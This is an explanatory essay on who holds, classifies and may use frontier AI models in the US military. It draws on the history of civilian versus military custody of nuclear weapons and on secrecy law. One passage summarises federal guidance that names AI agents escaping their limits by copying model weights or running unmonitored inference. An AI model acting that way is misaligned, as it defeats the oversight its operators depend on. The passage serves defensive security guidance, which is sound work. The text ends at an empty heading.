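# Military custody and control of powerful AI systems: who decides access, and how governments have handled systems they do not fully understand

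## What is being guarded, and the vocabulary of official secrecy

Military custody and control of AI covers the rules and habits by which a state decides who holds an advanced AI system, who may know of it, who may use it and who may order its use. Governments built such arrangements in the twentieth century for nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Officials now have to work out which of those arrangements fit software that a private company makes, sells to the public and replaces within months. The American armed forces are already large customers. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies as part of its effort to become an "AI-first fighting force", according to Task & Purpose's *Marines must complete new course on the 'practical application' of AI*. Most of the public record is American, and much current practice, in the United States and elsewhere,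 is secret.

### The model as an object

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines frontier models more narrowly, as highly capable general models that could have dangerous capabilities.

A model is a file or set of files. A developer trains it by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of simple arithmetic operations and gradually adjusting the numbers in that network to improve its outputs. The final numbers are the weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Running it, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually many of them in a data centre, which take in a user's text and compute a reply fragment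 by fragment. Inference needs far less hardware than training, so a thief who copies the weights of a frontier model gets the result of the training without paying for it.

Most users never handle a model's weights. They have access, which is permission to use the model, usually by sending text over a network to a data centre and receiving a reply. The company keeps the weights and can record the exchange, refuse the request or close the account. Some developers publish their weights instead. According to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* at NIST, the US government's standards institute, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Once other people have downloaded published weights, nobody can recall them.

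Copies of a model can differ. Anyone who holds the weights can change the model's behaviour by training it further on new examples. A company might do this to make a version for a government customer that answers questions the public version refuses. Engineers can also compress a model to run on fewer chips, and they save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training. "The model" is therefore often several related files stored in different places, and a rule that covers one does not automatically cover the others.

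Developers train some safeguards into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others are separate software around the model: filters on what goes in and out, monitors, and limits on which accounts may do what. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, and can weaken the refusals with some further training. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to watch the model, the "harness" (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host computer and the network, each as a separate layer. They also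 single out two ways an agent might keep running outside its limits, by copying model weights and by running inference that nobody monitors, so they have to guard against the software as well as human thieves.

### How a model differs from a warhead

People who write about controlling AI often draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do this and collected the objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and companies and other non-state actors do much of the research. Experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is developing quickly in an uncertain direction.

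For custody, the most important fact about a model is that it can be copied. An inventory will show that a warhead is missing, but someone can steal a model by copying it and leave the original in place. Guards therefore have to watch for the act of copying.

Models also differ from warheads in that nobody has to bring them to where they are used. A model can run in Virginia for a user in Okinawa who has never seen the machine, and the people who control the machine can cut that user off at any moment. A government programme produced American nuclear weapons, whereas the state is a customer for frontier models, and usually one among many.

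The last difference is that AI systems are replaced much sooner than warheads. The warheads in the American stockpile come from Cold War designs, while AI developers release new models within months, and the military tools built on them are replaced about as quickly. The Marine Corps began retiring its earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, about a month after the Pentagon unveiled a replacement in December 2025, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026). If officials spend a year testing a model, it may be out of use by the time they finish.

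The differences between AI and nuclear material can be overstated. Weights are useless without chips, and chips are physical things with a supply chain that governments can watch. Several works in Hatz's review treat chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium for that reason. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself informative. That is a good reason to study the history, but it does not justify borrowing any particular rule without checking whether it would work for a system that can be copied perfectly and run remotely.

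### Secrets, and who may read them

Classification is a government's formal decision that information is secret, at a stated level. In the United States Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. Barack Obama signed the order in that title on 29 December 2009, and its text is in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). It has three levels, which differ in the harm that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure:

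- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials with written delegated authority may initially classify information. Anyone who later quotes or summarises it must carry its marking over to the new document. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify something should leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level should choose the lower. Secrecy under the order lasts ten years if the official cannot name an earlier date or event for it to end, or up to twenty-five if the sensitivity of the information requires it. There are narrow exceptions for such things as the identity of spies and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

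A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level. It does not entitle them to read everything at that level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person sees only the secrets their task requires. According to the IT Law Wiki's summary of Obama's order, a reader must have shown eligibility to the head of the agency, signed a nondisclosure agreement and established a need to know the information. Agencies can waive the need-to-know requirement for former presidents and vice presidents, some of their former appointees, and historians. A compartment restricts access further, to people on a named list, and a clearance alone is not enough to see the secrets in it.

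An invented memo shows how classification levels and compartments work together. The memo is marked Secret and reports that two of the three radars at a naval base are broken. Its annex, which is marked Top Secret and belongs to a compartment, explains how the navy learned that a foreign submarine crew had noticed the broken radars.

The base's maintenance officer has a Secret clearance and needs to get the radars repaired, so she reads the memo but not the annex. An auditor has a higher clearance, Top Secret, but he reads neither because his job is to check payrolls. An intelligence analyst who tracks that submarine has a Top Secret clearance and is on the compartment's list, so she reads the annex, and also the memo if her work requires it. An admiral who is not on the list cannot read the annex either, because access does not depend on rank.

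The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, divided knowledge among its own staff in much this way. But this vocabulary developed to describe information, and a model is also a machine that does work. An officer can use a model every day without learning any secrets about how it was built, and an engineer who knows those secrets may have no right to use it on an operation.

### Five questions about one system

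It helps to separate five questions: who owns a system, who holds it, who may know about it, who may use it, and who may order its use. For an American nuclear weapon, the answer to most of them is the federal government, although in the early years a civilian commission had custody of weapons that only the military would have used. For an AI model on a military network, the answer varies from one question to the next.

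The Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil in December 2025. The platform offers commercial models, including Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that it has 1.7 million users. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth recommended it for writing documents, asking questions and doing research, which are all office tasks.

The companies own the models. What the department has bought is the use of them.

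Who holds the weights is harder to establish. Kyle Moschetto, a former Marine cyber officer quoted by Military Times, describes the platform as commercial tools inside government-level security, but that doesn't establish whose servers store the weights. The answer may also change, since Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the department would pursue its own computing power on its own installations, according to the War Department. If Google's model ran on an army base, the army would hold the weights, though Google would still own them.

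The department advertises GenAI.mil, so its existence is public, but the presence of the same model on a secret network might not be. Obama's order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has records whose existence is classified, so an outsider who asks about such a system may not learn whether it exists.

*Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform* (Smith, 2026) reports that a January 2026 Marine Corps message allows Marines, civilian employees and contractors to use GenAI.mil on government equipment. They may enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below the level of an official secret, but not classified data, health records or personal identifying details. These limits are set for the network, so they apply even to users with a Top Secret clearance.

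When a sergeant uses a model to draft a letter, the question of who has the right to order its use barely comes up. The user decides, must check the output independently, and answers for the result. The deputy commandant for information is the central authority for governing these tools across the Marine Corps, but that authority covers the rules for the tools, not military operations. If a staff officer asked a model to compare targets for a strike, the power to order the strike would still run through the chain of command. Neither the model's owner nor the holder of its weights has a place in that chain, though a company that ran the servers could in practice switch the model off. Task & Purpose reported that Major General John Jarrard told a Marine Corps exhibition in 2026, "We're not going to outsource kill, no-kill decisions to an algorithm," but he was describing his service's philosophy,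 which is weaker than a rule.

### "Super intelligence", and the agencies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a theoretical machine that surpasses people in every domain, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* points out. A navy paper on "SI" written after the order may therefore be about a chatbot. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts call the new term more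 aspirational than accurate.

So far, only the wording has changed. Agencies need not alter older regulations and contracts. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) describes a Navy memo that extends the new term to operation orders and wargame papers but keeps the old one for citing statutes. Marine Corps guidance of 23 October leaves the rules on security, privacy and responsible use as they were, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The new term's meaning could still change, because Trump also gave his science adviser sixty days to propose a legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

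Several bodies recur under old names and new:

- The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, runs the armed forces. Both names appear in federal documents of 2026. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, with its programmes unchanged.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of that department, intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Its director heads the committee that sets security rules for systems handling classified information, under a memorandum described by Hernandez (2026), in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*. Under an order of 2 June 2026 the agency also determines which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capability, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved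 AI Executive Order*, explains.
- The Commerce Department houses NIST and, within it, the government's centre for testing commercial models. In NIST (2026), a March presentation, it is still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, with one S. Its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, shortens to CAISSI, with two. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. An Associated Press story of November 2026 in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), resting on unnamed sources, has its officials recently receiving a request to report informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.
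- The AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing advanced models. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry.

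## Custody: who physically holds the system

Custody is physical or technical possession of a system. The custodian keeps the system in a building or on a machine that it controls, and counts, guards and looks after it. A custodian need not own what it holds or have any right to use it. For example, a bank that stores a customer's necklace in its vault does not own the necklace and may not lend it out. "Control" can mean either the power to give orders about a system or the practical ability to keep others away from it, and custody includes only the second.

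American nuclear weapons are the best-documented case. The main source is the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a secret study that the Pentagon later released with many of the numbers blacked out. In May 1948 a committee that linked the armed forces to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission listed the duties of a custodian of atomic bombs. The custodian had to account for the weapons and their parts, protect them in storage, inspect them, make what repairs it could, and make them available for training troops and for scientific study. The list did not include owning the bombs or having any power to order that one be dropped.

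The people who operate a weapon do not always have custody of it. In January 1969 the state National Guards manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. Some of their missiles had nuclear warheads, but the Guard crews could not have custody of the warheads because the crews were not Defense Department employees. A federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

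From the late 1950s, allied forces in Europe trained to fire American warheads and guarded the outside of the storage sites, while American units kept custody of the warheads. The rule was that nobody without authorisation should be able to reach a weapon except by force. The same demanding test can be applied to software.

### Why civilians got the bomb

The army's Manhattan Project held the first atomic bombs. After the war, Congress rejected a bill that would have let serving officers run the atomic programme and sit on its governing board. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons to a commission of five full-time civilians. The act's supporters thought that scientists would cooperate more readily with civilians, that other countries would find civilian control less alarming, and that such a powerful force belonged with civilians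 who answered directly to the president.

The Act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". He could therefore return custody to the military without a new law.

The commission took over the stockpile in the last weeks of 1946, and an executive order also gave it ownership of the weapons. When officials briefed President Truman in April 1947, the country had only about thirteen bombs. None of them were assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them.

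In January 1947 the services set up the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project under General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The project worked from Sandia Base in New Mexico, representing all the services in the military uses of atomic energy and training soldiers, sailors and airmen to handle the bomb. Its relations with the Atomic Energy Commission's staff on the same base were poor. In November General Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs without "actual custody of the completed weapons".

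The two sides debated custody in New Mexico in the last week of May 1948. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, opened with the technical case against military custody. He argued that the weapons were so complicated that skilled people had to inspect and test them continually, and that those people might see how to improve them in the process. He thought the military could not learn to do this work. He proposed that civilians keep the bombs, with an agreed procedure for handing them over quickly in a crisis.

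General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves, argued the services' case the next day. He said the weapons had to be at hand in an emergency under a single military command, and that men who would use a bomb in battle must already have handled, assembled and repaired it. In his written version, he added that the chain of command should run unbroken from the president to the units that fight. If two authorities controlled one function, he argued, confusion might leave something essential undone. He also argued that planners needed to know exactly where the weapons were and what condition they were in.

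Donald Carpenter, the businessman who by then chaired the liaison committee, proposed a compromise. He argued that the forces could already do everything on the custodian's list except the research, so they should take the bombs and let the commission's scientists in to study them. Lilienthal refused, conceding only that his commission could not keep custody of weapons at military bases overseas.

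Within days the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe while the atomic bombs stayed in America. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, formally asked for the stockpile on 21 July 1948. Truman refused, announcing on 24 July that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities. His letter to Forrestal gave four grounds: public policy, the close tie between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system, and the state of the world. He had told Forrestal that he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

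### How the weapons changed hands

Within two years, the forces had met Bradbury's technical objection through training. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) describes one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, where the commission had eleven people and the military about five hundred. Military teams inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs under the supervision of the commission, which had too few staff to do the work alone. The commission still had legal custody, but at least one commissioner had come to think of that as "an empty concept".

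Early atomic bombs had a removable nuclear core, or capsule, without which they could not produce a nuclear explosion, so the government could transfer custody of a bomb in parts. In June 1950 Truman transferred 90 bomb assemblies without cores to the military for training. After war broke out in Korea, he let the forces store more of them in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to fly out. In April 1951 he approved the transfer of a small number of cores, a decision he had made before calling in the commission's chairman to discuss it. The cores reached Guam in late June.

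In September 1952 Truman accepted the principle that the Defense Department should hold all atomic weapons stored abroad, and as many at home as readiness required. He kept the decision to use them. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, put the principle into practice in stages as the stockpile grew.

| End of fiscal year (30 June) | Weapons in the stockpile | What the armed forces were allowed to hold |
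|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | Nothing, apart from short loans for training |
| 1951 | 438 | Coreless bombs overseas, and a few cores on Guam |
| 1953 | 1,161 | Cores to match the coreless bombs at sites under sole American control |
| 1956 | 3,620 | Weapons at operating bases, up to 600 kilotons |
| 1959 | 12,305 | All weapons at operating bases |

Eisenhower set the 600-kiloton limit, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in August 1955. Larger weapons could go to the bases but stayed in the commission's custody. The commission posted a small detachment to each base and kept the cores in its own structures. Nobody could put a core into a large bomb unless the commission's custodian was present and approved. A practice alert in June 1955 had already exposed serious delays in handing over weapons. In spring 1956 Charles Wilson, then secretary of defense, complained that the double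 arrangement served no real purpose and that a civilian's presence aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

The Atomic Energy Commission gave up custody of nuclear weapons in steps. From 1956 its custodians were to release all finished weapons automatically if a senior commander declared a defence emergency. It withdrew its civilians from ships and aircraft, and from February 1957 military officers acted as its representatives at all the bases. Civilian custody of the largest bombs in the field then meant that a military officer held them on the commission's behalf. Eisenhower ended that arrangement in February 1959. The commission kept a reserve at storage sites, which it would release only on an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or higher, authenticated by a code word. The Pentagon history dates "final custody" to 1966–67.

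Nobody refuted Truman's argument about civil authority, but it lost ground because the armed forces wanted weapons close to the aircraft, there were soon thousands of weapons, and military personnel already did the daily work of custody. Newer designs also had the nuclear material sealed inside, which left no separate core to withhold. Coded locks later partly replaced withholding the core as a means of control.

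The Soviet Union also separated warheads from the units that would fire them, but it did so within the armed forces. The Twelfth Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry stored and maintained warheads and issued them to the rocket, air and naval forces. Missiles on alert had to carry their warheads, so the separation mattered most for weapons in storage and for shorter-range ones. The arrangement could stop a local commander from acting alone, but because the directorate was itself military, it did not put a civilian body between the high command and the warheads. Far less of the Soviet record is public.

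### Who holds the models

Before any government is involved, a frontier model often has two custodians, its developer and a cloud company, because developers train and run their models largely on cloud companies' computers. Amazon, for example, became Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner" in November 2024 (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). In such arrangements, the cloud company runs the buildings and disks that hold the model, but the developer normally holds the accounts and encryption keys that make the files usable, so neither can do much with the model alone.

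The agreements that the Pentagon announced in May 2026 add a third possible holder. Eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) will deploy their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Impact levels are the Defense Information Systems Agency's security grades for cloud computing (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*). Level 6 is for secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and in practice means something more sensitive than Level 6.

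The announcement does not make clear who holds the weights. It says the companies will "provide resources to deploy their capabilities", which could mean that a developer hands over a file or that it runs its own servers inside the classified network. The list includes both firms known for their models and firms that mainly sell computing. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts when the news came out, and WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that officials did not specify which models would run first.

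A secret network is kept apart from the public internet, so a model that serves it almost certainly runs on machines inside the network, with its weights on those machines. But a cloud company with cleared staff, rather than soldiers, could run the whole installation and sell the department a service. The contractor would then hold the weights, even though they would be inside a military network.

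There is better evidence about Anthropic, which is not among the eight, because it went to court. After a dispute over contract terms on military use, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers defence systems. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, argued that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the company could disable or alter its model in the middle of a war. His argument assumes that Anthropic kept custody of the system after delivery.

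The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, found no support for it. The judge treated these facts as undisputed:

- Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or to a prime contractor.
- Once deployed, the model is static. The company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see what users type.
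- The government version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.
- Nobody can update the model as they would ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and cloud providers and the department test each new one before use.

So a copy of at least one frontier model's weights has been on machines that its developer could not reach. The order does not specify whether the department, the contractor or a cloud company ran those machines. Its account of the technology relies on Anthropic's statements, which the government did not rebut. An independent inspection would be better evidence, but the government had a strong reason to produce proof that Anthropic could switch the model off remotely, and it produced none.

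Delivering the weights does not resolve another of the Pentagon's worries. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon argued the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy it cannot reach, but it can decline to supply the next one. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company can influence how its models work for the department "only prior to operational deployment". That opportunity recurs whenever the department wants a newer model, because each one requires a new deployment.

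### Where the comparison with the bomb holds

The 1948 argument that the military needed custody of atomic bombs to be ready for war also applies well to AI. An army that relies on a company's servers could lose access to a model if a cable were cut, the company went bankrupt or the two fell out. Holding its own copy protects the army against all three. The argument is stronger for software in one respect, because a developer can give the army a copy and still have the model, whereas a bomb sent to Guam could not be kept anywhere else.

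For the same reason, the comparison fails on the point that mattered most to Truman. While the commission held the cores, the air force had no usable bombs. A commission that held one copy of a model could not deny it to others unless it also held every other copy, including the developer's, the cloud companies', the intermediate versions saved during training, and any that a thief had taken. Giving a model back is no simpler. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. The commission no longer had a bomb once it handed it over, but an outsider has no sure way to check that an office has deleted its last copy of a file.

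Encryption could reproduce the divided custody of 1950. The developer would deliver encrypted weights and keep the key, much as the commission kept the cores, and the army would be unable to run the system until the key arrived. This would bring back the delays that the Joint Chiefs complained of and give the developer the switch that Michael feared.

The upkeep problem Bradbury raised is different for AI models. Bombs needed constant inspection and repair, and soldiers learned to do both. A deployed model does not wear out, so the guarding and counting are easy, but repair is hard. An operator can change the software around a model, but correcting the model itself takes further training, which needs specialists, data and a good deal of computing power. Of the six duties on the 1948 list, repair is the one that an army with only a copy of the weights is least able to perform.

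Political accountability also differs. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control of American nuclear weapons, traces "assertive" control to the 1946 Act. Lilienthal's commission and Forrestal's department both answered to the president, who could take the bombs from one and give them to the other. A company that keeps its weights is civilian only in the sense that it is not military. Its managers answer to its owners and to the law, and no voter chose them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, drew on the old argument about the chain of command when he wrote, in a post that MeriTalk quotes, that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". But the record in the California case shows that the company had no operational control to surrender, only the ability to make the next model, so Blanche had less to object to than he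 implied.

An army can copy a model with published weights and keep it without anyone's permission. Reflection, one of the eight companies, makes open-source AI, according to DW. Grogan argues that a government holding published weights controls the capability on its own terms, without depending on a vendor's policies or finances. The vendor cannot take the file back, but every rival can have the same file, and the publisher may keep its next model to itself. Grogan's argument also assumes that open models stay close to the best closed ones. If they fall behind, the army will still have its model, but it will be worse than the best closed ones.

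### A sealed copy

Suppose an army receives a frontier model. Army engineers load the weights onto machines in a guarded building, disconnect them from outside networks and seal the installation, so that soldiers can run the model but nobody can change it. The developer keeps its own copy, retrains it every month and sells the result to anyone it lawfully can.

An army that holds the system on its own machines decides who may enter the building, who may question the model and what happens to the answers. The machines keep running if the developer goes bankrupt or objects to a war. The model also stays the same, so test results from January still apply in June, which customers of a monthly subscription service cannot assume.

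But the developer also has the January version and can keep studying its weaknesses. If it finds a serious fault in March and corrects it in April, the army's copy still has the fault, and the army may not know. By the end of June the developer has made perhaps six newer versions. This hardly matters if the army uses its model to summarise reports. But if the army uses it to look for security flaws in enemy software, and the enemy has bought or stolen the June version, the model the army is guarding is weaker than the enemy's.

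A military that holds a sealed copy of a model could break the seal and accept a new version each month, but it would have to test each one within weeks, and the developer could reshape the model's behaviour with every update. It could instead retrain its own copy, but it would need the training data, the code and people who know how to use them, none of which the developer delivered. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project faced a similar task at Sandia in 1947 and had about 1,500 trained people by 1950, but its weapons did not change every month. To get the exclusive control that the 1946 Act gave the commission, the military would have to take every copy and stop the developer from making more, which would mean closing the business if the model were on public sale.

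## Classification: whether a model can be made an official secret

A state that wants to keep a model from others could declare it secret instead of taking every copy. The maker would keep the model but could no longer sell it or show it to anyone without a clearance. In the United States, officials' power to do this depends mainly on who made the model, for whom, and from what data.

The ordinary rule for classification is Executive Order 13526, which Obama issued in 2009 and which was still in force in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) report *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official can classify information only if its disclosure would likely cause harm and it concerns one of eight subjects. A frontier model could fall under several of these, including weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or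 technological matters relating to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The text of the order on ISOO's site includes this condition in its definition of "information", so the order doesn't cover knowledge that a company holds purely on its own account, however dangerous it is.

### A company's model, a contractor's model and a model trained on secrets

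Suppose a company trains a model with its own money, on data it collected, and discovers that the model can find serious flaws in banking software. The subject qualifies for classification and the danger is easy to describe, but the government did not make the model, commission it or buy it. Officials could argue only that the government controls it. Obama's order does not define "control." A 1995 order defined it as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information, but no agency originated this model.

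Letting government testers examine the model would not change that. But the testers' findings belong to the government, which can classify them. Similarly, Lennett reports that the government uses a classified process to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. A company could therefore be free to sell a model even though its own staff may not read the official test results. Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition, or classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

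The government could meet the ownership condition by buying the model. Meeting it by compulsion would be harder. The Defense Production Act lets a president put the government's orders ahead of private ones, but *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that it is a weak basis for keeping weights or research from the public.

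The government could classify a model adapted under a defence contract because the contractor produces the adapted weights for the government, even if the contractor owns them. If a company trains its commercial model further on sonar recordings for the navy, the navy could classify the new weights, the recordings and the fact that the work took place. The company could go on selling the commercial model, which existed before the contract. A harder case is a better training method that the engineers discover while doing the navy's work and want to use in their next public release. Under the order, a contractor who comes across something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. That is a long time at the pace of AI releases, and the agency may decide to classify the method.

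The government's case for classifying a model is strongest when the model was trained on secret data. The rule that markings carry over to new documents also covers information generated "in new form", which describes a model that can reproduce the secret reports it learned from. The Pentagon has considered making such models. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes how a copy of a company's model would be trained on classified material in accredited data centres, relaying an MIT Technology Review report that cites an unnamed defence official. Until then, commercial models on secret networks had received classified documents only as input, which does not change their weights. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it rarely and only with a clearance. Owning the data does not settle who owns the trained weights, but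 the weights would be just as secret if the company held them.

The usual marking rules are hard to apply to such a model. Officials are supposed to mark which portions of a document are secret so that the rest can circulate. Nobody can go through billions of weights and mark the ones that hold a surveillance report, so the cautious course is to classify the whole file at the level of the most secret item in its training data. Even a model trained only on unclassified government records might be classified, because officials may classify a compilation that reveals something its separate items do not.

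### Secret from the moment of creation

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception to the ownership condition. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has released it. Under the statute's terms, a physicist who works out a new bomb design at home has created a secret, even if no official has classified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and Obama's order leaves its handling entirely to the Act.

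The Act makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. In 1954 Congress loosened the rules to allow a civilian nuclear industry, letting companies see some of the secrets and officials release data that posed no "undue risk". Courts have had few chances to examine these rules. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors usually charge even leaks of nuclear secrets under the Espionage Act, and often avoid trials altogether because the evidence could reveal more than the leak did.

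Only one case has directly tested the doctrine against a publisher. In early 1979 The Progressive, a Wisconsin political monthly, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland. Morland had no clearance. He had used published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to work out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb, by which a fission explosion sets off the fusion stage. He wanted to show how little the secrecy protected. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data wherever he had found it, and asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication.

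Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, forbidding the magazine to publish the disputed technical material. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a weapon takes a large industry and many specialists, but that it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He weighed the harm to free speech if he wrongly silenced the magazine against the nuclear war he feared might result if he wrongly let it publish. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case on the grounds that those papers were historical and that no statute had authorised an injunction against them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one here.

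The magazine appealed. On 16 September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in November. The injunction had lasted about six months. No higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret, and Warren's order binds no other judge.

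### Secret patents and published codes

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only when an inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if no public money went into it. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can claim compensation if they comply, but they can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years if they don't. Mark and Scher trace the power to a 1917 statute. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022, according to Patent Office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Britain's Patents Act of 1977 contains a similar power.

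This law would apply to few frontier models, because an order can only follow a patent application, and companies protect their weights by keeping them secret. A patent application for a new training method could lead to an order, but if the government used this power often, companies would probably stop filing such applications.

The NSA tried this and other powers on academic cryptographers, who in the 1970s began publishing in a field that governments had largely kept to themselves. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the engineers' professional body as a private member, warning that papers at a coming conference might break the arms export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers himself, on the advice of the university's lawyers. In spring 1978 the Patent Office put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and on a voice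 scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. It lifted both orders within months, after protests. That May, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to block publication of private cryptographic research would be unconstitutional.

The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then turned to persuasion. In 1981, a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, and some did so. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. The scheme gave the NSA no power to block publication if an author disagreed.

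In the early 1990s the US government listed strong encryption software as a munition. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to put his encryption program, Snuffle, online and learned that he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that his code was speech under the First Amendment. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules again, and the suit ended on a technicality. As with The Progressive, the government's retreat meant there was no final ruling.

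### The proposal for an AI version of Restricted Data

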